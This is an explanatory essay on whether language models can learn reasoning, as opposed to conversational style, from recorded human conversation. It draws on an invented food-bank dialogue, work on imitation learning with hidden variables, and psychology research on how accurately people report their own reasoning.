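# Whether language models can learn reasoning from recorded human conversation

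## What the question asks and how an answer can be tested

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, and its abilities come from the text its developers trained it on. Most of that text is writing, such as web pages, reference works and books. But people also reason aloud in interviews, debates, meetings and podcasts, and software can turn recordings of them into transcripts. Transcripts might give a model examples of people weighing reasons and disagreeing about them, or little more than examples of how people sound when they do so. Experiments can help decide between these possibilities if researchers first define what would count as reasoning.

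An invented exchange, written like a speech transcript, shows the difference. Joan and Tariq volunteer at a food bank that gives each household one bag a week. A man who collected a bag on Monday comes back on Thursday afternoon for another. "I mean, he's standing right there," says Tariq. "He's hungry. You just, you give him the bag." Joan answers, "Yeah, no, I know. But we've got nine bags left and eleven families still to come. So somebody's already going home with nothing." Tariq says, "Okay, but they're not here, are they? He is." Joan thinks about it. "No. Sorry. Not today."

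The surface of this exchange is its conversational form, which includes "I mean" and "Yeah, no", the false start in "You just, you", the short turns, and the way Joan agrees before she refuses. Tariq's stated reasons are that the man is hungry and present, and Joan's is that nine bags are not enough for eleven families. From here on, "reasoning" means the steps that lead from what a speaker knows to a conclusion and that would change if the facts changed. Joan could say "Yeah, no" with any number of bags on the shelf, but her objection counts as reasoning because it would no longer hold if there were fourteen.

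Much of the reasoning behind what Joan and Tariq said is missing from the transcript. Joan heard that morning that the supplier had cancelled Friday's delivery, so nobody who misses out today can come back tomorrow. She also assumes that a family with nothing this week has a stronger claim than a man who has had one bag. Tariq has noticed that about a third of the families on the list never turn up on a Thursday, which would mean seven or eight come and there is a bag to spare. These are examples of unstated reasoning, meaning steps or knowledge that shaped what someone said but do not appear in the record. Joan and Tariq disagree about how many people are coming at least as much as about whether absent people count, but someone who had only the transcript would see only the second disagreement.

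### How developers train a model on text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In their example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the text "So long and thanks for". Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin compare the training method, next-token prediction, to a guessing game that the computer scientist Claude Shannon described around 1950. One player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and hears the right answer after each mistake. Training corrects a language model by slightly changing its parameters, the numbers inside its neural network, so that the right word becomes more probable next time.

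The usual score is the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text. If the passage continues with "all", the model in the example scores log 0.44, or about −0.82. If it continues with "the", the score is about −1.11, and a perfect prediction would score zero. Over a whole text of T tokens the scores add up:

log p(x₁, …, x_T) = Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Training pushes this sum towards zero. The sum gives no extra weight to the words that carry an argument. In Joan's reply, "know" after "Yeah, no, I" counts as much as "nothing" at the end, although only "nothing" relates to nine being less than eleven. The words don't mention the cancelled delivery, so training never corrects the model about it directly.

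Pretraining is the first and longest phase, in which the model learns to predict the next token in very large amounts of general text. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. A model at this stage continues text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, one early model produced another request of the same kind. To address this, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In instruction tuning, a common form of fine-tuning, the model still predicts one token after another, but it is corrected only on its predictions of the response, not the instruction. Transcripts can be used in either phase, and a result from one phase may not hold for the other.

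In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. The reward may come from people who choose the better of two answers, or from an automatic check where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics. Developers use the second kind of reward to train models that write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text before an answer, also called a chain of thought. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines a trace as a sequence (s₁, …, s_k, a), where each s is a step and a is the final answer. Joan's side of the exchange nearly fits this definition. She has nine bags, she expects eleven families, somebody will go without, and her answer is "Not today". But the shortage alone doesn't settle who should go without, and Joan never said the step that does, which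 is about whose claim is stronger.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who holds that models can learn reasoning from conversation may be claiming any of three things, and they need different evidence.

- **Transcripts contain reasoning.** This is a claim about people and recordings, and nobody needs to train a model to investigate it. One could read transcripts and count how often a conclusion comes with reasons that bear on it. If Joan had said only "Not today", there would have been nothing to count.
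- **A model can extract that reasoning.** Transcripts could be full of arguments and training could still leave a model with "Yeah, no" and little else. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, report something close to this for typed material such as comments, reviews and emails: models that they fine-tuned on people's responses caught the tone well but frequently expressed the opposite opinion.
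- **Transcripts teach reasoning better than other text of equal size.** The condition about size matters because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, a model's performance depends mainly on its number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computation spent. A developer who adds a billion words of podcasts may see an improvement that a billion words of textbooks would also have produced.

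The comparative claim matters most to anyone deciding what to record or buy. It can be false even if the other two are true.

### Four tests that separate reasoning from style

Suppose a model trained on transcripts of many Thursdays at the food bank has learned only Joan's style. The transcripts all come from a lean winter in which bags always ran short and Joan always refused. The model reproduces her manner exactly, including her habit of agreeing first and refusing afterwards, but it does not grasp the comparison between bags and families. A real model has already learned a good deal in pretraining, so each test below must compare it with the same model before it saw the transcripts.

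**Performance on new problems.** The tester changes the fact that Joan's reasoning depends on, so that there are now fourteen bags for eleven families, with the same man at the door. Her argument no longer justifies refusing him, so a model that had learned it would hand over a bag, while the imitator would still refuse. On a test with equal numbers of shortages and surpluses, the imitator would score 50%, getting every shortage right and every surplus wrong. The test needs both kinds of problem, because with only shortages the imitator would score 100%. The problems must also be absent from the training text. Jurafsky and Martin describe how published test questions end up in training data taken from the web, which makes the scores overstate what the model can do.

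A tester can corrupt the reasoning in the transcripts while keeping their form, then train one copy of a model on the true transcripts and another on the altered ones. In the altered version Joan says, "Yeah, no, I know. But we've got eleven bags left and nine families still to come. So somebody's already going home with nothing." This keeps every filler but breaks the argument. If the first copy does better than the second on new problems, it must have learned something from the argument. The imitator would score 50% after either kind of training.

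*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides a model for this design, using mathematical reasoning traces written by another language model. Training on intact traces raised average accuracy from 56.7% to 66.3%, while training on traces with all the steps shuffled gave 56.1%. Shuffling would be a poor choice for conversation because the order of turns is part of conversational form, so it would damage the form as well as the reasoning. A difference of zero is also hard to interpret in a real model, because the model may have learned only style, or it may already have been able to compare nine with eleven and had nothing to learn from Joan. The kind of damage matters too. When Li and colleagues replaced half the digits in the traces with random ones, accuracy fell by only about two points.

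**Predicting a speaker's later stance or decision.** A stance is a speaker's position for or against a claim. Suppose that the following Tuesday forty bags have arrived, eleven families are due and the man is back. The tester gives the model these facts and asks what Joan will do. Anyone who followed her argument would expect her to say yes, but the imitator predicts another refusal. If Joan refuses on eight of the next ten occasions, the imitator gets those eight right by repeating her last position and gets the other two wrong. Overall accuracy can therefore mislead, and the informative score is the one on the occasions when she changes her position.

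Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, collected the kind of data this test needs from typed discussions. Each of 2,788 people privately rated a claim on a six-point scale, exchanged posts and chat messages with three others in turn, and then privately rated the claim again. The tester can use the second rating as a prediction target separate from the wording of the messages, which is useful because people can express the same stance in many ways. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a person might express the same disagreement as "bad idea" or, sarcastically, as "well, what a promising start". No model should be expected to score perfectly on this test, because Joan's decisions also depend on things like the cancelled delivery, which a model may be unable to infer from her words alone.

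**Transfer to an unfamiliar subject.** A vet has three doses of antivenom left and five bitten dogs on the way. The owner of a dog that had a dose this morning asks for a second. This problem has the same structure as Joan's but shares almost none of its vocabulary. The imitator can only apply its habit of refusing, which again gets half of a balanced set right. The same model might well have done better before it was trained on any transcripts. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) uses the usual kind of transfer test. It fine-tunes small models on science questions, then measures them on unseen chemistry questions and separately on mathematics and programming.

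How far the new subject should be from the old one is a matter of judgement. In one version of their test, Chuang and colleagues kept 32 of their 107 discussion topics out of training. This is a real but modest change of subject, since the new topics are still controversial claims discussed in the same way. A model that fails on problems at the vet's might still have learned more than style, because it could have learned to reason only about food parcels. Failure on a new subject is therefore weaker evidence that a model hasn't learned to reason than failure on new problems within the old subject.

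### Why sounding human, or pleasing a judge, is not one of the tests

In the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. *Who are you?* (2026) recounts an experiment in which interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to adopt a human-like persona. Jones and Bergen, who ran the experiment, report in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that the same models did not reliably pass without such instructions. The instructions did not change the models' parameters, so whatever the models had learned about reasoning was the same in both conditions, but the test results differed. Even ELIZA, a 1960s program that substituted phrases, passed for human in 23% of its games.

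Raters who judge quality can make a similar mistake. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models on tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers, many of them from typed conversations that users had shared. Crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts and rated about 70% of them as equal or better. But the training did not improve the models' accuracy on tests of knowledge, factual questions and programming, and it lowered accuracy on some of them. One imitation answer about machine learning had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was wrong throughout. When the researchers trained a model on questions resembling those in one of the tests, its accuracy on that test rose sharply, which shows that the tests could detect real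 learning.

The models in that experiment are now old, but the problem remains, partly because researchers often use language models instead of people as judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five such judges on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. In a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to raise concerns about measuring reasoning this way.

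The food-bank imitator would probably do well with either sort of judge. Told that there are fourteen bags, it produces "Yeah, no, I know. But we've got fourteen bags left and eleven families still to come. So somebody's already going home with nothing." This sounds like Joan and includes numbers and a "so". A rater has to compare fourteen with eleven to notice that the conclusion doesn't follow. Judges are more useful for narrow questions, such as whether a sarcastic comment is for or against a policy. These usually have a right answer, and researchers can check the judge against people on a sample before relying on it.

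## What predicting the next word of a conversation can teach, in theory

Some theorists argue that a model can predict people well only if it represents what they believe and want. They conclude that training on people's words should also teach it something about their thinking, even though next-token prediction does not explicitly require reasoning.

### The argument from good prediction

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, sets out most of this argument. It has four premises.

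1. **What people say depends on what they believe and want.** Andreas borrows a standard model from philosophy, in which a speaker's beliefs B and desires D lead to an intention I, and the intention leads to an utterance U. The training text contains only U.
2. **Earlier words are evidence about B and D.** A speaker's beliefs and aims mostly stay put for the length of a conversation, so her first few turns narrow down what they could be.
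3. **That evidence helps to predict later words.** A model that uses it can therefore reach a better log-probability than one that doesn't.
4. **Training finds the improvement.** The model ends up with some internal representation of B and D, and its output depends on that representation.

The first three premises seem fairly safe for most conversation. The fourth is an empirical claim, which Andreas illustrates with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labels for who wrote what. Halfway through an unseen article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average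 for one type of author, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

Andreas cites a similar effect in real text. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings, and a single unit tracked whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy. Raising or lowering the unit's value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. But a model could track whether a reviewer likes a product without understanding the reviewer's reasons. Andreas describes such findings as narrow slices of belief and intention, and he warns that models often infer the wrong hidden variables when they have to learn them from unlabelled data.

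Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, goes further and argues that predicting what a speaker will say can take more ability than the speaker has. Joan can make an arithmetic slip without effort, but predicting which slip she will make requires knowing a good deal about her. A person may also spend hours on a paragraph that a model has to predict in one pass. Commenters on the post objected that this describes what training rewards, not what a trained model becomes. One pointed out that the best possible score reveals little about the score a particular, limited system will reach. This objection seems right, so Yudkowsky's argument adds no support for the fourth premise. A model may never learn to compare nine bags with eleven families, even though training would reward it for doing so.

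Even perfect prediction would give the model the speaker's beliefs, which may be false. Tariq thinks that a third of the families never turn up on a Thursday, and a good predictor of Tariq would talk as if that were true. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes the general point that what people say matches the world only if there is little bias between the world and their beliefs, and between their beliefs and their intentions.

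### Bender and Koller's objection

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. The paper defines form as anything observable, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, which concerns something outside language. On this view, understanding an expression requires recovering the intent from it, and a learner that sees only expressions cannot do so because it has nothing outside language to connect them to.

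Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate islands and type messages to each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the line and takes one speaker's place. It can handle small talk. When the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it answers "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages usually got replies like that. When she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what to do with some sticks, it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" That reply doesn't show what later models can do, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

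The octopus's reply, "Cool idea", has the form of conversation but no reasoning behind it, and it works because the reader supplies the meaning. The food-bank imitator raises the same worry, but Bender and Koller also claim that more text could not fix the problem. They argue that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that the octopus cannot learn a rule that covers new messages, which is much of what their opponents dispute.

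Andreas replies that text carries traces of its writers' intentions, which a model that predicts whole documents can pick up. Bender and Koller could answer that the author types in his encyclopedia are only patterns of which statements occur together, which is still form. The disagreement is then about whether meaning requires some contact with things outside the text. Reasoning may require less, since an octopus that had never seen a bag or a family could still learn that nine of anything is too few for eleven people to get one each.

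Bender and Koller also claimed that a model trained on all the Java programs on a public website could not learn what the programs do. Colleagues pointed out that such code includes unit tests, which state the correct output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner able to recognise these tests could learn from them, but they count the tests as information beyond form. Transcripts sometimes contain a similar check on a speaker's reasoning, as when Joan predicts on Thursday that two families will go without and someone mentions on Friday how many did.

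### Unstated reasoning as a hidden variable

A formula makes it easier to see when prediction would reward a model for working out what a speaker was thinking:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z | x)

Here x is the transcript so far, y is what comes next, such as a decision, and z is the unstated reasoning. The symbol Σ_z means a sum over every possible z. The term p(z | x) is the probability that the speaker has reasoning z in mind, given the transcript, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that she would continue with y if she did. The products of these two terms add up to p(y | x), the probability that a perfect predictor assigns to y.

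Suppose x ends just before Joan's decision, y is a refusal, and z is whether she has heard that Friday's delivery is cancelled. Say the probability that she has heard is 0.3, and that she would refuse with probability 0.9 if she had heard and 0.6 if she hadn't. The formula gives the probability of a refusal as 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, write the same formula for language models, with an integral in place of the sum. They note that nobody computes the right-hand side in practice, because nobody knows what z looks like. Developers instead train the model to predict the left-hand side directly. Training therefore rewards the answer 0.69 however the model arrives at it, and a model may arrive at it just by counting Joan's refusals, without representing deliveries. One training method for dialogue does use the formula directly,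 and other methods write z into the text.

Sometimes a model can compute z from the transcript. If Joan mentions nine bags and eleven families and then says only "Not today", the shortage follows from the numbers even though she never states it. A model that works it out will predict her words better than one that doesn't, at least if the transcripts include some days with bags to spare. Next-token prediction rewards reasoning here, though the reasoning may be too hard to learn. Yudkowsky gives the example of a list in which each line holds the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. The product determines the primes, but he does not expect a language model to find them when they are large.

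In other conversations z depends on something that no one recorded. No computation on the transcript can recover z, so the best a model can do is average over the possibilities. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains systems to copy recorded experts, have long studied this problem. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives the example of a system that learns to drive from recordings without access to the speed limit the human driver was obeying, and concludes that imitation is impossible there. Only missing facts that the expert knew can have been part of her reasoning, and *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes these from noise that the expert didn't see either.

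Many real conversations fall between these extremes, because a later remark can reveal the missing fact. If Joan says "see you Monday, if there's anything to hand out", a cancelled delivery becomes more likely. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses clues like this in the recorded history to infer what the expert could see. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that an imitator can eventually match, or nearly match, an expert's average performance if the history reveals enough. But that guarantee applies to systems that try out their own actions during training. Systems that learned only from recordings succeeded under some conditions and failed under others, with a sharp boundary between them.

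### A doctor who never mentions the test result

The reason for a decision can be missing from a conversation altogether, as in this invented example. A doctor admits 60% of her patients to hospital and sends the others home. She decides entirely from a blood test, which she reads on a screen and never mentions, and nothing else in the conversation hints at the result.

A perfect predictor trained on her transcripts gives admission a probability of 0.6 for every patient. If it samples its answer, picking at random according to its probabilities, it agrees with the doctor 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Out of 100 patients it admits about 60, as she does, but it sends home about 24 of the 60 she would have admitted. It could reach 60% agreement by admitting everybody. More transcripts or a larger model would not help, because the transcripts don't contain what distinguishes the patients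 she admits from those she sends home.

The decision in this example also contributes very little to the training loss. Measured in bits, using logarithms to base 2, the loss for predicting a fair coin toss is one bit. The average loss for the decision is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4, or about 0.97 bits. If the decision takes one word in a transcript of 1,000 words, and the other 999 words have a loss of 3 bits each, the total is about 2,998 bits, and the decision accounts for roughly 0.03% of it.

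Suppose the doctor reads the result aloud. Learning to use it would reduce a model's loss by at most 0.97 bits per transcript, while learning her greetings, her fillers and the usual order of her questions might reduce the loss on the other words from 3.5 bits per word to 3, or by about 500 bits per transcript. Training changes the parameters in whatever direction reduces the loss fastest, so one would expect a model to learn her manner of speaking long before it learns to use the blood test result.

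I would not read too much into the exact ratio. Developers train on many transcripts, and a small improvement in prediction that recurs in all of them can still be worth learning, especially once the model has little left to gain from predicting style. If the doctor spends fifty words explaining her decision, the test result also helps the model predict more than one word. But the example does show that average log-probability is a poor measure of reasoning, because even when the doctor reads the result aloud, a model that ignores it scores within about 0.03% of one that uses it perfectly.

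### Imitating someone who knows more

Once a model samples "we're going to keep you in", it has to continue from those words, which creates a further problem. Ortega and colleagues explain it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert has been told which box holds the prize, so she always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that show which box she opened and what was inside, but not what she had been told.

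The model predicts correctly when the expert chooses the box. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize. When the model chooses the box itself, it picks box 1 at random. Because box 1 always held the prize when the expert opened it, the model now predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model has treated its own action as evidence about the world. The imitation doctor would make the same mistake. Every recorded patient who heard "we're going to keep you in" had a bad result, so after saying this, the model would go on to talk as if this patient had one too.

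As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues treat the model's own actions as interventions. If θ is the hidden fact and a is the action, ordinary updating gives P(θ | a), which jumps to 1 in the box example. Treating the action as an intervention gives P(θ | do(a)), which stays equal to P(θ), because choosing a box blindly gives no evidence about where the prize is. They compared the two approaches in a simulated game with five slot machines, where the best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The simulated expert chose the best machine 60% of the time. They show three runs of twenty rounds for each approach. Two of the runs with ordinary updating settled on a wrong machine, while all three runs with interventions ended up mostly on the best one.

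The problem arises only if the hidden fact influences both what the expert does and what happens next, and the imitator cannot infer that fact from its observations. When the observations are very informative about the hidden fact, the two approaches give almost the same predictions. The remedy also requires a correct account of what causes what. The training procedure that Ortega and colleagues propose requires an expert to say what she would have done at each point.

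Recordings cannot provide that. If the model hands over a bag where Joan refused one, the transcript doesn't show what would have happened next. Another transcript in which Joan did hand one over may come from a day when a delivery was on its way. Ortega and colleagues stress that a larger dataset would not solve this, and in 2021 they called learning from recordings alone an open problem. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) applies the same analysis to language models, with the people who wrote the training text as the experts. The problem arises when a model speaks or acts in someone's place, but not when it only has to predict Joan's next decision from a real transcript.

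### When intermediate steps help

Models can also write a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace adds no new information about the world, but Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, propose that it helps when the training text covers the world in small overlapping pieces. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Pages about France name the capital and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages do both. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can connect two facts it learned separately.

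In symbols, they estimate C from A by going through B:

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) P(B | A)

This is the earlier formula with B as the hidden step, and it holds when B captures everything that A reveals about C. Prystawski and colleagues prove a theorem for a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. They assume that the model sees only neighbouring pairs in training, and that it minimises its prediction error plus a term that pulls its predictions towards treating all values as equally likely. Under these assumptions, estimating the relationship between distant variables by going through those in between is always less biased than answering directly. The direct answer is a blind guess, because the model has never seen the pair together, while the chained answer is a mixture of the truth and a blind guess.

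They then trained small language models from scratch on artificial data, generated from networks of 100 linked variables, and tested them on strongly related pairs that never appeared together in training. Generating other variables before the answer helped the models when each training sample covered a group of closely linked variables, but made no substantial difference when each sample covered nearly all the variables. When the samples grouped variables that had little to do with one another, the models learned no reliable links to chain together, and their answers moved closer to each value's overall frequency. For pairs that had often appeared together in training, direct answers were already nearly perfect.

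The training samples in this experiment were lists of values in random order, so the models learned to chain facts without any examples of someone doing so. Models might learn from conversations in the same way. In one recording, a volunteer mentions that a cancelled delivery leaves the shelves empty the next day, and in another, somebody turns people away because the shelves are empty. A model could combine the two even if nobody in the recordings had. But every link has to appear in some transcript, and people may not mention a link that everyone in the room already knows. Prystawski and colleagues did not test real text, and they say that their results apply to simple worlds of true-or-false facts.

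### When worked reasoning is rare

In most conversations, people presumably state far more conclusions than full arguments. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) studies an artificial version of this. Each problem is a list of numbers, all +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. Some training examples show the running product step by step, and the rest give only the answer. When the list is long, learning to produce the answer in one step is extremely hard for a neural network, but learning each step of the running product is easy.

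After next-token prediction, their models wrote long answers with probability p and got them right. The rest of the time they wrote short answers, which were no better than coin tosses. With p at 25% and answers sampled at random, this gives an overall accuracy of 62.5%. But if the model always picks the most probable next token, its accuracy depends sharply on p. A long answer begins with the first number on the list, and a short answer happens to match that number half the time. Having written it, the model continues with probability

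p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

which is more than one half only if p is above 1/3. Below that threshold the model always stops early and guesses. With lists of 50 numbers and p at 25%, models were still guessing after more than 12 million training sequences.

Reinforcement learning changed this within a few rounds. It rewards correct answers, and since long answers are always correct and short ones only half the time, long answers make up a larger share of what the model learns from next. A share of p again becomes 2p / (1 + p). One round raises a share of 25% to 40%, which is past the threshold, while a share of 5% takes four rounds to pass it. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100%, and the answers grew from one token to fifty.

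Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simple linear model instead of a transformer, the kind of network language models use. The proof assumes that every long example is correct, that the reward checks each written step, and that long examples do not become exponentially rarer as the lists get longer. The researchers saw similar behaviour in a real language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on school mathematics problems of which only 5% came with worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its performance to that of a model fine-tuned on worked reasoning for every problem.

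This means that explanations could be rare in transcripts and still be useful. But the assumptions are hard to meet with recorded conversation. People who explain themselves aloud make mistakes and skip steps, and Tsilivis and colleagues leave noisy reasoning to future work. The reward also needs a right answer to check against, and people don't agree on whether a family with nothing has a stronger claim than the man at the door.

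Reinforcement learning would not fix the model of the doctor either. If the model is rewarded whenever it agrees with her, then out of 100 sampled decisions, about 36 correct admissions and 16 correct discharges are rewarded. Admissions make up 69% of the rewarded decisions, so after another round of training the model admits more people, and further rounds push its admission rate towards 100%. Once it admits everyone, it agrees with the doctor 60% of the time, up from 52%.

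## Whether people say aloud what they reason

Joan may have refused the man because he was rude to her on Monday, and thought of the shortage only when Tariq objected. Her statement that nine bags won't stretch to eleven families would then be a justification made afterwards, meaning a reason that a speaker finds for a conclusion she has already reached. Such a justification can be a good argument, and a model might learn something about shortages from it. But it would be a poor guide to how Joan decides, because she would refuse the same man even if there were fourteen bags on the shelf.

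A transcript rarely shows which of the two it contains. Psychologists have tried to find out by changing something that affects people's judgements and then checking whether people mention it when they explain those judgements.

### When people give the wrong reason

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gathered many experiments of this kind and added several of their own. In one, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

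In an older experiment, from 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord moving as if by accident, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord when he asked how they had got the idea. Maier first showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the real hint had helped.

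Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a reason often answer with whatever would plausibly cause such a decision, without consulting any memory of how they decided. A stocking's weave, unlike its place on a table, is a plausible reason to prefer it. On this account, people are sometimes right about their reasons, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application. Participants read a long file about a woman who wanted to work as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied details such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The participants rated her and then said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how much each detail would influence them. The two groups gave nearly the same answers, with correlations between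 0.77 and 0.99. For ratings of her intelligence, the true effects of the details had a correlation of 0.94 with the participants' reports and 0.98 with the outsiders' guesses. For how much the participants liked her, their reports had a correlation of −0.31 with the true effects.

A language model trained on such explanations is in the same position as the outsiders. It could learn to predict the explanations very well from common beliefs about why people like or dislike each other, without learning anything about how the speakers had decided. Those beliefs are useful where they are right, as they were about intelligence. But predicting people's explanations well would not be evidence that the model had learned their reasoning.

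Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in the case against self-reports. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A detail can also matter without being the main cause, so a participant who named something else was not always mistaken. Critics who reanalysed the job-application data found signs that the participants had some access to their own thinking.

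### Which reports Ericsson and Simon trust

The best-known reply came three years later from Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They argue that a report's accuracy depends on what the speaker was attending to and how soon she speaks. Short-term memory holds only a few items, which people can report directly while they remain there. People can later retrieve some of these items from long-term memory, but retrieval is patchy and can bring back the wrong thing. If the speaker never attended to the information, she can only infer it.

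This predicts, for example, that someone multiplying 45 by 17 in their head can say intermediate results aloud, such as 315 for 45 times 7, because they have to keep them in mind. Someone adding 3 and 4 just recalls the answer, so has no steps to report.

Ericsson and Simon put most trust in a person who thinks aloud while working on a problem, saying whatever is in mind without explaining it. They also trust someone who recalls a particular piece of thinking immediately afterwards. They distrust answers about how a person generally does things, how she would have acted in other circumstances, or why she did something, because such questions can lead her to theorise. A person who is asked "Did you use X as a subgoal?" can say yes without remembering anything, so an unprompted mention of X is better evidence.

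Ericsson and Simon apply these rules to the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson had collected. In one, participants took a dummy pill that would supposedly cause palpitations and then accepted electric shocks of increasing strength. Those who could blame the pill for their symptoms tolerated far more shock than the others. When an interviewer asked why they had taken more than average, none could answer from memory, because they had not been comparing themselves with other people. Ericsson and Simon also point to a neglected detail of Maier's experiment. Only people who described the solution as arriving in a single step failed to mention the moving cord.

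When people report what they are doing at the time, their words can match their actions closely. In one set of card-sorting experiments, participants stated the rule they were following on each trial and put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Stating a rule while following it is much easier than explaining why one likes somebody. Ericsson and Simon concede that the studies of social judgement provide little information about what people attended to, so they could only speculate about what a better interview would have found. Their reply defends thinking aloud against Nisbett and Wilson's criticism, but it doesn't show that the shoppers' explanations were accurate.

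The two sides also agree more than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. Both accounts imply that answers to "why" questions, which interviewers routinely ask, deserve suspicion.

Even a good think-aloud record has gaps. Practice makes steps automatic, and automatic steps don't pass through short-term memory, so they go unspoken. A new doctor may work through a patient's symptoms aloud, where an experienced one recognises the illness at once and has no steps to report. The experts whose judgement is most worth training a model on may therefore voice the fewest steps. People also tend to fall silent when a problem gets hard. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that such a record is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

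### Whether talking changes the thinking

Even a complete record could mislead if people think differently when they have to talk. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did, with an average correlation of −0.03. Asking them to describe or explain their thoughts improved their performance. All kinds of talking tended to make them slower.

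The improvement shows that asking people for explanations changes what they think, so explanations are a less faithful record of ordinary thinking than think-aloud records. But they may be better examples to learn from. A developer could prefer explanations for training a model to reason well, and think-aloud records for training it to predict what people decide when nobody asks them to explain.

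An average near zero can hide effects in particular tasks that cancel out. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had 24 students do four kinds of task, sometimes silently and sometimes while thinking aloud. Thinking aloud made no reliable difference to accuracy on anagrams or picture puzzles. It lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three three-digit numbers in their heads. Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for this, because such sums already fill short-term memory. But thinking aloud also raised accuracy by 20 points when students chose the better of two gambles, a task where the theory predicted no effect. Russo and colleagues conclude that researchers should test for such effects in each task instead of relying on the theory. They also asked students to recall their thoughts straight after each problem, a method Ericsson and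 Simon trusted, but found substantial forgetting or invention in all four tasks.

Until recently, studies of this kind were small because someone had to transcribe and code every recording by hand. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated most of that work. They recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Given 2, 4, 6 and 9, for example, a player might notice that 9 − 6 = 3, 4 × 2 = 8, and 3 × 8 = 24. Speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the operations the player considered, in order.

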